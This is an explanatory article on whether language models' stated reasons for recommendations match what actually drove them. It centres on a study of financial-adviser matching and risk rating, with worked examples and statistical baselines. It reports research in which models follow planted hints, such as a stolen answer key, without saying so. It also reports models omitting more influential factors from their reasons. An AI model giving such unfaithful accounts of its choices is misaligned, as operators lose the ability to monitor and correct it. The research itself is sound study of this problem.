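# Do language models state the real reasons for their recommendations?

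## What a stated reason claims and how the claim is tested

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to text from a user. People now use these models to choose things. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) quotes industry tracking that found roughly 40% of travellers in the United States planned a trip with generative AI tools in 2025. Such models can also match a client with a financial adviser or rank applicants for a job. When a user asks for a recommendation, the model usually gives an option and a sentence or two on why it is the right one. The stated reasons may not be the ones that actually influenced the choice, and researchers have found ways to check this by experiment.

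*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who use a model's stated reasons to monitor a system, diagnose its errors, or decide when a human should look at an output. If those reasons point to the wrong part of the input, the operators' monitoring will focus on the wrong part too.

Suppose a model writes "I recommend A because of X, Y and Z". A factor is one piece of information in the input that could affect the recommendation, such as a client's age or a hotel's price. X, Y and Z are the cited factors, and all others are uncited. A reader will at least infer that X, Y and Z affected the choice, so the model might not have recommended A if they had been different. Most readers also assume that no uncited factor mattered more, because the model would have cited it. If the list looks like a ranking, they also assume that X mattered more than Y,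 and Y more than Z.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Pawar and colleagues point out that a model can rank the three factors it cites almost perfectly and still leave out a fourth that had more influence than any of them. Repeating the same reasons doesn't show that they are correct either, because a model may give the same three every time and still be wrong.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

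A stated reason is faithful if it matches what influenced the model's choice, and plausible if people find it convincing. If a model recommends a hotel only because it came first in the user's list, giving that reason would be faithful, even though it sounds absurd. Citing the hotel's excellent location would sound sensible but be false.

The distinction between a convincing explanation and an accurate one is older than today's chatbots. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against conflating the two, which they found researchers often did. In their example, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program made its prediction, the judge is worse off than with an explanation nobody would believe.

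Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected two ways to test whether an explanation shows how a model reached its output. Asking people to rate the explanation measures its plausibility, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model did so. Checking whether the explanation helps people make better decisions also fails. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached its answers.

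Language models make the problem worse because they are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for friendly interfaces pushes developers towards more plausible explanations, possibly making them less faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness in a measurable way, by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with the concepts that truly were. Readers can identify the implied concepts from the explanation itself, but finding the ones that truly were influential takes an experiment.

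An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks, instead of looking for a single counterexample.

### Two meanings of "this factor mattered"

"Her age mattered to the recommendation" can mean that age was necessary, in that a different age would have led to a different recommendation. It can also mean that age was sufficient, in that her age alone, with everything else about her hidden, would have led to the same recommendation. In experiments, a factor's necessity score is the share of reruns in which changing that factor changes the recommendation. Its sufficiency score is the share of reruns in which keeping that factor and hiding the others preserves the recommendation.

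A factor can be sufficient for a recommendation without being necessary for it. Suppose a client is 64 and has written that she wants help with retirement income. The pool of advisers contains one retirement specialist, and either fact alone would lead the model to recommend him. If her age is changed to 30, her stated goal still leads the model to recommend him, and if her goal is changed instead, her age still does. Both factors get a necessity score of 0 and a sufficiency score of 1. An experimenter who only changed factors one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any influence, although the recommendation depends only on these two factors.

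A factor can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) uses a toy model with three yes-or-no factors weighted 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The model gives a positive output when the weights of the factors present add up to at least 0.5. With all three present, the total is 0.6. Removing the 0.4 factor lowers the total to 0.2 and flips the output, so that factor is necessary. It is not sufficient, because the total is only 0.4 when it is the only factor present. Removing just one of the 0.1 factors leaves a total of 0.5, so the output stays positive.

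*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating the necessity and sufficiency of a cause as two separate questions about what would have happened. In ordinary logic the two are mirror images, since if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, but the paper explains that causes do not behave this way. Suppose Alice took an aspirin and has no headache. The necessity question is whether she would have one now if she had not taken the aspirin. The sufficiency question is whether an aspirin would have cleared the headache of somebody who has one and took no aspirin. (The recommendation experiments ask a simpler sufficiency question, since they just hide the other factors.) Nobody can rerun Alice's evening, but an experimenter can give a language model the same input again with one line changed,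 as many times as the budget allows.

The two readings also differ widely in real systems. Pawar and colleagues scored the factors that eight models cited when recommending financial advisers. The factors' rankings by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A stated reason can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other, so anyone testing it has to specify which sense they mean.

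### Three kinds of test

The most direct test is to change one factor in the input, leave the rest alone, and count how often the recommendation changes. That count is the factor's measured influence. Pawar and colleagues do this with client profiles. Matton does something similar with questions in ordinary prose, which have no field to overwrite, so a second language model rewrites the question to change the value of one concept while keeping the text natural.

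This test is useful because it examines the recommendation the user received. It can miss a real reason when either of two factors is enough on its own, as with the 64-year-old client, because changing one leaves the recommendation the same. The result also depends on the replacement value, since changing the client's age from 64 to 30 may alter the recommendation when changing it to 60 would not.

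Another approach is to vary all the factors at random over many choices. Baig and colleagues asked twelve models to pick one of five invented hotels, and randomly assigned each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews, other attributes and place in the list. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main part of the experiment. Because a high rating was no more likely to come with a low price than with a high one, any advantage of highly rated hotels must come from the rating. The average marginal effect measures this advantage as the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one of its attributes changes and all others vary at random. It is less of a problem here if either of two factors alone would be enough to produce the choice, since the second factor is absent in some of the choices. Because the result is an average, it may show that ratings strongly affect a model's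 choices in general without showing whether the rating decided the choice that one traveller saw.

The remaining method fits a statistical model to the choices and asks which factor best accounts for each. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models pairs of options described by four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. In one setting the options were two drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two things:

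log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is that attribute's regression weight. Their product is the attribute's contribution to the choice. For example, suppose safety has a weight of 1.0 and efficacy a weight of 0.8, and drug A beats drug B by one level on safety and two on efficacy. Safety then contributes 1.0 and efficacy 1.6, so efficacy influenced this choice more, even though the model gives safety more weight overall.

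Freedman and Toni compared the attribute that contributed most to their regression's predicted choice with the attribute the language model named as most important. On problems held out from the fitting, the regression predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time, and the two attributes matched in about 61% of cases. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the regression rather than in the stated reasons. The regression mispredicted about one choice in five, so it will also misidentify some of the attributes that drove the choices. Freedman and Toni call it a reconstruction of the decision, not "direct access to ground truth".

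All three methods observe a model's inputs and outputs, but not the computation in between. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a faithful explanation as one that reflects the underlying computation as closely as possible. By that standard, agreement between a model's stated reason and its behaviour is only indirect evidence that the reason is faithful. It is still relevant evidence for someone who receives a recommendation. A client who reads that the model chose her adviser because of her age wants to know whether it would have chosen a different adviser if her age were different, and the model's behaviour can show that.

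### A worked example

Suppose a user gives a model a list of laptops and asks it to pick one. The model picks a laptop and cites its battery life, weight and price, in that order. An experimenter then changes the chosen laptop's battery life and asks again ten times. She does the same with weight and then with price. Finally, she reverses the order of the list, which the model did not mention, and asks another ten times.

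| What changes | Cited by the model? | Times the choice flips, out of 10 | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery life | Yes, as the main reason | 8 | 0.8 |
| Weight | Yes, second | 3 | 0.3 |
| Price | Yes, third | 1 | 0.1 |
| Order of the list | No | 5 | 0.5 |

The explanation ranks the cited factors correctly (8, 3, 1), and battery life was the strongest of the four influences. But the order of the list had more influence than either weight or price, and the user would not learn this from the stated reason. A test of the ranking alone would miss the omission and give the explanation full marks.

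A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the experimenter should also rerun the original list unchanged. If the choice changes in one of those ten reruns too, the experiment has not shown that price had any influence. Ten reruns is also a small sample. If weight and list order each changed the choice 40% of the time in the long run, their counts would still differ by two or more in about half of such experiments. Leaving out a factor with more influence than a cited one is common in actual measurements. In the adviser experiment of Pawar and colleagues, 57.6% of responses left out a factor that changed the choice more often than the weakest of the three cited ones.

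### From planted cues to ordinary factors

The first experiments of this kind used quiz questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) studied reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, also called a chain of thought. They planted a cue in the input, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Such cues led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to wrong answers, reducing accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks, and their traces gave arguments for those answers without mentioning the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions and added one of six hints towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched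 to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model.

Given that range, it would be wrong to say simply that models hide their reasons or that they disclose them. The rate also depends on the grading method and the hint. Young's two methods of grading the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. In their traces, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of final answers did. The lower figure is the relevant one for the many users of a recommendation who see only the final answer.

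Planted cues allow a clean test because the experimenter knows exactly what she added, and a quiz question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the cue. Recommendations are harder to test because there is usually no single right adviser or hotel, and the factors that matter were already in the input. A model also shouldn't use a hint from a stolen answer key, whereas a client's age or a hotel's price is a legitimate reason, so how often models acknowledge such hints is a poor guide to how often they acknowledge legitimate factors. Quiz tests also don't measure the weight or order of factors, since they record only whether the trace mentions the cue. A stated reason that includes three of the eighteen factors in a profile omits fifteen, but this counts against it only if one of the fifteen affected the choice more than one of the three.

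## Matching clients with financial advisers

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, published in September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at the American bank BNY compare the factors a model cites with the measured influence of each factor on its answer. They use two tasks, recommending a financial adviser to a client and rating the risk of a user's request to a chatbot.

The adviser task is close to the bank's own business. ThinkAdvisor's *BNY Pershing to Launch RIA Referral Program* (2026) reported that BNY planned a service called BNY Advisor Match, which would refer people looking for financial advice to advisers who use the bank's Pershing division. BNY's page for advisers, *Ask how we can help support your next stage of growth*, advertises an AI-powered platform that matches them with investors. One field in the experiment's client profiles is named "heard_about_advisor_match", but the paper does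 not link the experiment to BNY Advisor Match, and all the clients and advisers in the experiment are fictional.

### Clients, advisers and models

Pawar and colleagues made up 100 clients. Each profile has 18 fields, and each field is one factor. Five describe the client's finances: financial goals, investible assets, net worth, annual income and whether the client owns a business. Four give age, marital status, education and occupation. Seven more include how the client likes to communicate, how much a retirement plan matters and how clear the client's goals are. The last two are free-text notes, one on what the client wants in an adviser.

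The pool of 13 advisers is the same for every client. Each adviser's record includes their location, licences, practice focus, the amount of money they manage, the generation of clients they look for, and their style of explaining things and building trust. The model reads the client's profile and all 13 records, recommends one adviser, and lists exactly three fields in order of importance.

The instructions help the model a lot by telling it to consider the same two questions that the experiment later scores: whether the outcome would change if a field were different, and whether that field alone would determine the outcome. The request also tells the model to judge how well an adviser's practice focus, target generation, asset range and approach fit the client's needs. These criteria draw attention to the client's goals, age and assets, so a model could cite those three by repeating the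 request even if another field had decided its choice.

Four of the paper's eight models are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to off, low, medium or high. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An average over the eight therefore gives GPT-5.4 half the weight.

### Why the model had to pick from a list of names

A model that phrases its own reasons may write "retirement goals" one time and "planning for later life" the next. An experimenter cannot easily tell whether these are the same factor, or which field to change to test them. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the three reasons, with different numbering, tone and format. Twelve let the model choose the wording, and one required it to choose from the 18 field names.

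They then measured positional instability, the fraction of the three places in the list whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. In the adviser task, it fell from 0.929 with free wording to 0.235 with fixed names. In the risk task, it fell from 0.858 to 0.240. Most of the original instability therefore came from paraphrasing, which fixed names remove.

The remaining 0.235 is still substantial, since almost a quarter of the places in the list held a different field on a repeat for the same, unchanged client. The fixed names also make the stated reasons less like those users normally see, because a chatbot usually gives reasons in sentences, without a list of permitted ones.

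### How the scores work

Let *a* be the adviser the model first recommends to a client. For each factor *j*, the experimenter makes three reruns with *j* changed and three with only *j* kept. The two scores are:

N(j) = (reruns with j changed in which the model does not recommend a) / 3

S(j) = (reruns with only j kept in which the model recommends a) / 3

N is the necessity score and S the sufficiency score. With three reruns, each can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

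Pawar and colleagues change a factor by replacing its value with a contrasting one. Age, income, assets and net worth come in ordered bands, and each band becomes the one equally far from the other end of the list, so the lowest becomes the highest. A yes becomes a no, and a score of x on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 11 − x. A category or a free-text note becomes the valid alternative that shares the fewest words with the original.

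Suppose a client, Ruth, is between 55 and 64 and wants an income in retirement. She has $500,000 to $1 million to invest, rates the importance of a retirement plan at 9 out of 10, and asks for plain explanations. The model recommends Adviser 7 and cites her financial goals, age and investible assets, in that order.

To test the necessity of her age, the experimenter changes it to 25–34 and leaves the other 17 fields alone. In three reruns the model recommends Adviser 7 twice and somebody else once, so age gets a necessity score of 0.33. To test its sufficiency, the experimenter restores Ruth's real age and replaces the other 17 fields with the word "unknown". The 13 advisers' records stay as they were. The model now recommends Adviser 7 once in three reruns, so the sufficiency score is also 0.33. Repeating this for four other factors might give these results:

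| Factor | Place in the model's list | Contrasting value | Necessity score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial goals | First | Saving for a child's education | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Age | Second | 25–34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Investible assets | Third | $100,000–$250,000 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| What she wants in an adviser | Uncited | Detailed charts and data | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Importance of a retirement plan | Uncited | 2 out of 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

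Pawar and colleagues count an omission when an uncited factor scores strictly higher than the lowest-scoring cited factor. Ruth's age has the lowest necessity score of the cited factors, 0.33, even though the model put it second. Her note about what she wants in an adviser is uncited and scores 0.67, so the response has an omission. Comparing the note with the third cited factor would have missed this omission, because their scores are tied. The response also has an omission under sufficiency, because the importance of a retirement plan is uncited and scores higher than her assets, the lowest cited factor at 0.

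A separate measure, Spearman's rank correlation, tests the order of the cited factors. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, and it averages 0 when they are unrelated. Ruth's three cited factors get 0.5 for necessity, because age and assets are swapped, and 1 for sufficiency. If all three cited factors have the same score, they can't be ranked, so Pawar and colleagues leave that response out of the average.

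### The effect of the replacement value

Pawar and colleagues used Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to test how much necessity scores depend on the replacement value. When they substituted contrasting values, the first, second and third cited factors had mean necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. When they substituted "unknown" instead, the scores were lower, at 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254.

The researchers also tried small changes, such as moving a client to the next age band. On a separate set of clients, the mean score for the first cited factor was 0.573 with a contrasting value and 0.412 with a similar one. Surprisingly, such small changes altered the recommendation about 41% of the time. Perhaps several of the 13 advisers suited a typical client almost equally well, so the model could pick a different one after a small change, or even with no change.

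The rule for 1-to-10 scales also makes some tests much weaker than others. If a client rates the importance of a retirement plan at 1, the rerun changes the rating to 10, but it changes a rating of 5 only to 6. A low necessity score in the second case might only mean that the rating hardly changed.

Sufficiency scores have a different problem, which is that the test sets 17 values in every profile to missing. Pawar and colleagues used contrasting values in their main necessity test because a missing value might itself affect the recommendation. A model that knows only a client's marital status may fall back on an all-purpose adviser. If it also recommended that adviser for the full profile, marital status will look sufficient even if it had no effect on the recommendation. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that the same explanation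 can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. They conclude that experimenters have to define the distribution explicitly. The distribution used for the adviser scores consists of almost entirely blank profiles, which a real matching service would rarely see.

Other definitions of sufficiency avoid the blanks. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write the two questions from the aspirin example as probabilities:

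PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

where x and y mean that the cause and the outcome are present, x′ and y′ mean that they are absent, and the subscript shows what the experimenter sets the cause to. The adviser study's necessity score is close to PN, since Ruth already has her age and her recommendation. Its sufficiency score is further from PS. For Ruth's age, measuring PS would mean finding younger clients who did not get Adviser 7, making them 55–64, and counting how many now do.

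An earlier paper with the same lead author came closer to this. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) studied a conventional classifier trained on medical records. To score a value's sufficiency, they took similar records that lacked the value and had the opposite classification, inserted the value, and counted how many changed classification. Every record in that test is complete. The 2026 test is easier to run, but a high score doesn't show that giving another client the same value would lead to the same adviser.

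### Chance in the reruns

Pawar and colleagues report that they ran every model at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. Three reruns of the same input would then agree, and every score would be 0 or 1.

A model given the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 0 doesn't always give the same answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this to small differences in how hardware handles decimal numbers, which can change one word and then everything after it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in two small models. GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Those figures count any difference in wording, so a recommendation would probably change less often.

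Four of the eight models (GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5) probably ran at their companies' default settings, where answers vary more, instead of at temperature 0. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off and returns an error at any other effort level. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes the same kind of error for that model. Google lets developers set a temperature for Gemini 3.5 Flash but recommends removing it from all requests. With only three reruns, one stray answer moves a score by 0.33, enough to create or remove an omission.

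### How often a stronger factor went uncited

Under necessity, 57.6% of adviser responses had an omission, and under sufficiency 58.1% did, so the three cited factors were more often than not different from the three that mattered most. Picking three fields at random would do worse, leaving out a stronger one over 99% of the time if no scores tied.

The first factor the model cited was usually a strong one, with a mean necessity score of 0.731, compared with 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third. The strongest uncited factor in each response averaged 0.698, making it nearly as influential as the first cited factor and clearly more influential than the other two. Its mean sufficiency score was 0.492, higher than that of any of the three cited factors.

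These averages are somewhat biased against the models. The model names its first, second and third factors before anyone runs the test, but the experimenter picks the strongest uncited factor afterwards, from up to 15 scores. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high. When Pawar and colleagues compared the three cited factors as a group with the three strongest uncited ones, the two groups had nearly the same average.

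The order of the cited factors was only a weak guide to their influence. Its mean correlation was 0.349 with the necessity scores and 0.354 with the sufficiency scores. That is better than an arbitrary order, but worse than a ranking of three that always swaps two neighbouring factors, as Ruth's did.

The models' stated reasons were more accurate across many clients than for any one client. The fields they cited most often were largely the ones with the most influence on average. A bank could therefore learn a good deal about what generally drives its recommendations by counting citations, but an employee would learn much less from them about why a particular client was matched with a particular adviser.

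### Rating risky requests

In the second task, which uses the same method, the model acts as a safety monitor. It reads a request to a chatbot and rates the risk from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each request combines an ordinary question with three or four risky passages. These passages come from eight possible categories, including personal data, illegal advice, profanity and jailbreak attempts (passages meant to get a chatbot to ignore its rules). As in the adviser task, the model cites three factors, here chosen from the eight categories.

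Because the passages are separate pieces of text, the experimenter can test whether one is necessary by deleting it. To test whether it is sufficient, she keeps that passage and the ordinary question and deletes the other risky passages.

Omissions were much rarer in the task with risky passages, at 25.8% of responses under necessity and 8.9% under sufficiency. The order was also better, with mean correlations of 0.431 and 0.580 respectively. But a model has far less opportunity to leave something out in this task. If it cites three risky passages, none remain uncited in a request that contains three, and only one remains in a request that contains four. The adviser task always left 15 fields uncited.

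The 8.9% is also low partly because most sufficiency scores were close to 0, since one risky passage seldom earned the same rating as three or four together. The third cited category averaged only 0.042 and the strongest uncited one 0.112. When both score 0, they tie, and a tie cannot count as an omission. The gap was wider for necessity scores, which averaged 0.224 for the third cited category and 0.365 for the strongest uncited one.

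This task also produced an error that counting citations would not correct. The models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although two other categories had more influence on the rating. Jailbreak attempts are conspicuous, and people expect a safety monitor to object to them. A security team that sorted requests by their stated reasons would overestimate the influence of jailbreak attempts on the ratings and might focus on the wrong threat.

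### Differences between models

The correlation between stated order and measured influence varied widely from model to model:

| Model | Adviser task, necessity | Adviser task, sufficiency | Risk task, necessity | Risk task, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
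| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered its reasons best in the risk task, but Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 at low effort each beat it on one of the adviser measures. Haiku 4.5's ordering in the risk task was almost unrelated to necessity. If each of the five models counts once, instead of GPT-5.4 counting four times, the average for the adviser task stays at about 0.35 for necessity but drops from 0.354 to about 0.30 for sufficiency.

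In the adviser task, Opus 4.6 was better than Sonnet 5 at citing the right factors but worse at putting them in the right order. Opus 4.6 left out a stronger factor in 51% of responses under necessity and 52% under sufficiency, against 64% and 76% for Sonnet 5. To assess the order, Pawar and colleagues averaged each factor's necessity and sufficiency scores and compared the result with the order the model stated. The correlation was 0.445 for Sonnet 5 and 0.178 for Opus 4.6. An organisation choosing between the two would need to decide whether omitting factors or misordering the cited ones matters more to it. Some of Sonnet 5's omissions may be noise if its reruns were not at temperature 0.

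The models' stated reasons matched one another far more closely than they matched the models' measured behaviour. In the adviser task, the overlap between the fields cited by any two models averaged 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1. For fields that both cited, agreement on their order averaged 0.873, and 0.936 between the four GPT-5.4 settings. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a stated reason is faithful. The models may all be giving the standard view of what should matter in choosing an adviser, and the request had already specified what each should look for.

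### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5.4 is the only model that Pawar and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. As effort rose, the share of adviser responses with an omission under sufficiency fell from 76% to 40%. This suggests that a model that reasons for longer is more likely to cite the factors that could have produced the recommendation by themselves.

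The order of the cited factors did not improve steadily with more reasoning. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 with reasoning off to 0.428 at low effort and 0.452 at medium, then fell to 0.353 at high. Its correlation with sufficiency was highest at low effort. Most of the gain came from switching reasoning on, but OpenAI's interface does not accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on, so the comparison may mix the effects of the two changes. A model that reasons for longer may also recommend a different adviser, in which case the two lists of reasons explain different choices.

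Prompts that told the model how to think about its explanation were less successful. Pawar and colleagues tried four. One had the model simulate what would happen if factors were different, one had it break the decision into parts before ranking them, one combined several attempts, and one had it criticise and revise its first answer. None consistently brought the stated order closer to the necessity scores across models and tasks.

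### Ranking every factor

A model allowed to cite only three factors might leave out a fourth that it could have reported. Pawar and colleagues examined this in a small pilot where GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, ranked every available factor for 40 inputs in each task.

In 55.0% of responses in the adviser task, at least one factor that the model ranked below third had a higher necessity score than the weakest of its top three. The limit of three was therefore not the main cause of the omissions, because the list had room for the stronger factor and the model ranked it too low. The fourth factor scored higher than the third in only 7.7% of responses. The stronger factors were mostly ranked below fourth or scored higher than the first or second factor, and a list of four would have missed many of them.

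The top of the ranking was still informative. Mean necessity fell from 0.359 in third place to 0.208 in fourth, and the top three had higher average scores than the next three. In the risk task, mean necessity instead rose from 0.202 in third place to 0.667 in fourth. Pawar and colleagues treat the pilot as exploratory and do not use it to recommend a length for explanations.

### The authors' own limits

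Nobody outside the bank can rerun the experiment on the same inputs. Pawar and colleagues withheld the client records because they built them from BNY's proprietary templates, and the risk prompts because some contain harmful material. They published the other prompts, the fields and the substitution rules, so another team could build a similar test with its own clients. Since they drew each field's value from a prepared pool, their client records may combine traits in ways that real clients rarely do.

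The scores record whether a recommendation changed, but not by how much. Replacing a retirement specialist with a nearly identical one counts the same as replacing her with an adviser to young entrepreneurs. In the risk task, a drop from 5 to 4 counts the same as a drop from 5 to 1. Pawar and colleagues also did not judge whether the recommendations were good or fair, so a reason they count as faithful could still accompany bad advice.

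The main results apply only to lists of three field names, and the paper makes no claim about whether an explanation in ordinary prose would be complete. The study involved no users, so it did not test whether clients or bank staff would understand the three cited factors or make better decisions with them.

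## What the adviser result can and cannot show

The 57.6% figure could reflect models hiding their real reasons or being wrong about them, because the adviser experiment records only which factors a model cites and how its recommendation changes. To hide a reason, a model would have to recognize it as a reason and then withhold it. The pilot in which GPT-5.4 ranked every factor suggests error more than concealment, since the model named the stronger factors but ranked them too low.

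Even as a measure of error, 57.6% is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no insight into its own choices would score.

### The score of a model that cites at random

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call a test gameable to the extent that a model can score well on it even when the factors the model mentions have no statistical relation to the factors that matter. A test that only checks whether an explanation mentions the influential words is completely gameable, because a model can repeat the whole input. Correlations are safer, because a model whose stated factors are unrelated to the ones that matter can expect a score of 0. The 0.349 correlation between stated order and necessity in the adviser task can therefore be compared with 0. Pawar and colleagues do not report the equivalent baseline for the omission rate, which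 is how often a model that cited factors at random would leave out a stronger one.

A rough answer takes one formula, which is an illustration and not a result of their study. Suppose that changing a factor either always flips the recommendation or never does, that each factor has the same probability *p* of flipping it, independently of the others, and that the model picks its three cited factors at random. An omission then requires at least one cited factor that does nothing and at least one uncited factor that flips the choice:

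omission rate = (1 − p³)(1 − (1 − p)¹⁵)

Here p³ is the chance that all three cited factors flip the choice, and (1 − p)¹⁵ is the chance that none of the 15 uncited factors does. If only one factor is uncited, as in a chatbot request with four risky passages, the second bracket equals p.

| Share of factors that flip the choice (p) | Omission rate with 15 uncited factors | Omission rate with 1 uncited factor |
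|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 79% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 20% |

The model is equally uninformed in both columns, so the lower omission rate for risky requests (25.8%, against 57.6% for advisers) is poor evidence that models explain their risk ratings better.

The published averages suggest a realistic range for p in the adviser task. The three cited factors have a mean necessity score of 0.584, and the three strongest uncited ones 0.561. The other 12 must average between 0 and 0.45, the mean score of the third-strongest uncited factor, so the average across all 18 factors is between 0.19 and 0.49. For p in that range, the formula gives an omission rate of 88% to 97% for a model that cites factors at random. By this estimate, the real models did much better than chance.

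The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If half of all recommendations flip whichever factor the experimenter changes, and the other half never flip, then p is 0.5 and the formula gives about 87%. But the true omission rate is zero, because all 18 factors tie for every client. Real clients probably include some of both kinds, depending on how many advisers suit them.

It would be better to calculate a baseline directly. Anyone with the scores from the adviser experiment could do this by drawing three fields at random for each response and applying the same comparison, with no new model calls.

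*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In it, 20 language models explained why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for public housing. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the denial. Every model passed more often than the same number of facts chosen at random, by margins of 0.04 to 0.70. Arunkumar V then drew the random facts only from those that belonged to some true reason for the denial. All 11 smaller open models passed less often than this stricter baseline, and the most advanced commercial models passed about as often.

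### What the published averages already imply

Most of the 57.6% follows from the mean necessity scores that Pawar and colleagues report for the three cited factors and the strongest uncited one. If every score is 0 or 1 and the scores are independent, these averages are also probabilities, and they give an omission rate of

(1 − 0.731 × 0.583 × 0.482) × 0.698 ≈ 55%

This calculation, like the others in this part, is based on the paper's averages but does not appear in the paper. It means that the headline figure of 57.6% largely restates those averages. Changing the second or third cited factor often has no effect, while changing some uncited factor usually has one. Quoting the averages and the 57.6% as two separate findings against the models therefore counts the same thing twice.

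Neither assumption holds exactly. If some recommendations are sensitive to any change and others to none, more responses end in ties, which lowers the omission rate. Partial scores raise the rate, because 0.67 is higher than 0.33 where two all-or-nothing scores might have tied.

The strongest uncited factor had a mean sufficiency score of 0.492. If every score were 0 or 1, an uncited factor would have scored 1 in 49.2% of responses, and the omission rate could not be higher than that. The reported rate is 58.1%, so some scores must have been partial. This means the models must sometimes have given different recommendations in three reruns of an identical input, despite the reported temperature of 0.

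Such variation could make accurate stated reasons look inaccurate. Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that each rerun is an independent draw, and that for every client the three cited factors flip the choice in 73.1%, 58.3% and 48.2% of reruns, while each of the 15 uncited factors flips it in 25%. The stated reasons would then be perfect, because every cited factor is stronger than every uncited one and the order is right. But with only three reruns per factor, some uncited factor would outscore the weakest cited one by chance in about 76% of responses. The highest-scoring uncited factor in each response would average 0.71, very close to the 0.698 in the study.

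The same two assumptions also predict the correlation between the stated order and the necessity scores:

| | If reruns always agree | If each rerun is a separate draw | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate | 55% | 76% | 57.6% |
| Correlation of order with necessity | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.349 |

If reruns always agree, the models often misjudge which factors matter for a given client, but if each rerun is a separate draw, the experiment produces all of the apparent mistakes. The published omission rate is closer to the first case, which suggests that many of the mistakes are real, but fragile choices would lower the rate in both cases. The published correlation is about halfway between the two. Ten or twenty reruns for a few dozen clients, including reruns with nothing changed, would do more to show how many of the mistakes are real than testing another eight models.

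### Three cited factors against three uncited ones

Comparing groups of three avoids comparing the best of fifteen with the worst of three. The two groups scored almost the same, at 0.584 versus 0.561 for necessity and 0.264 versus 0.261 for sufficiency.
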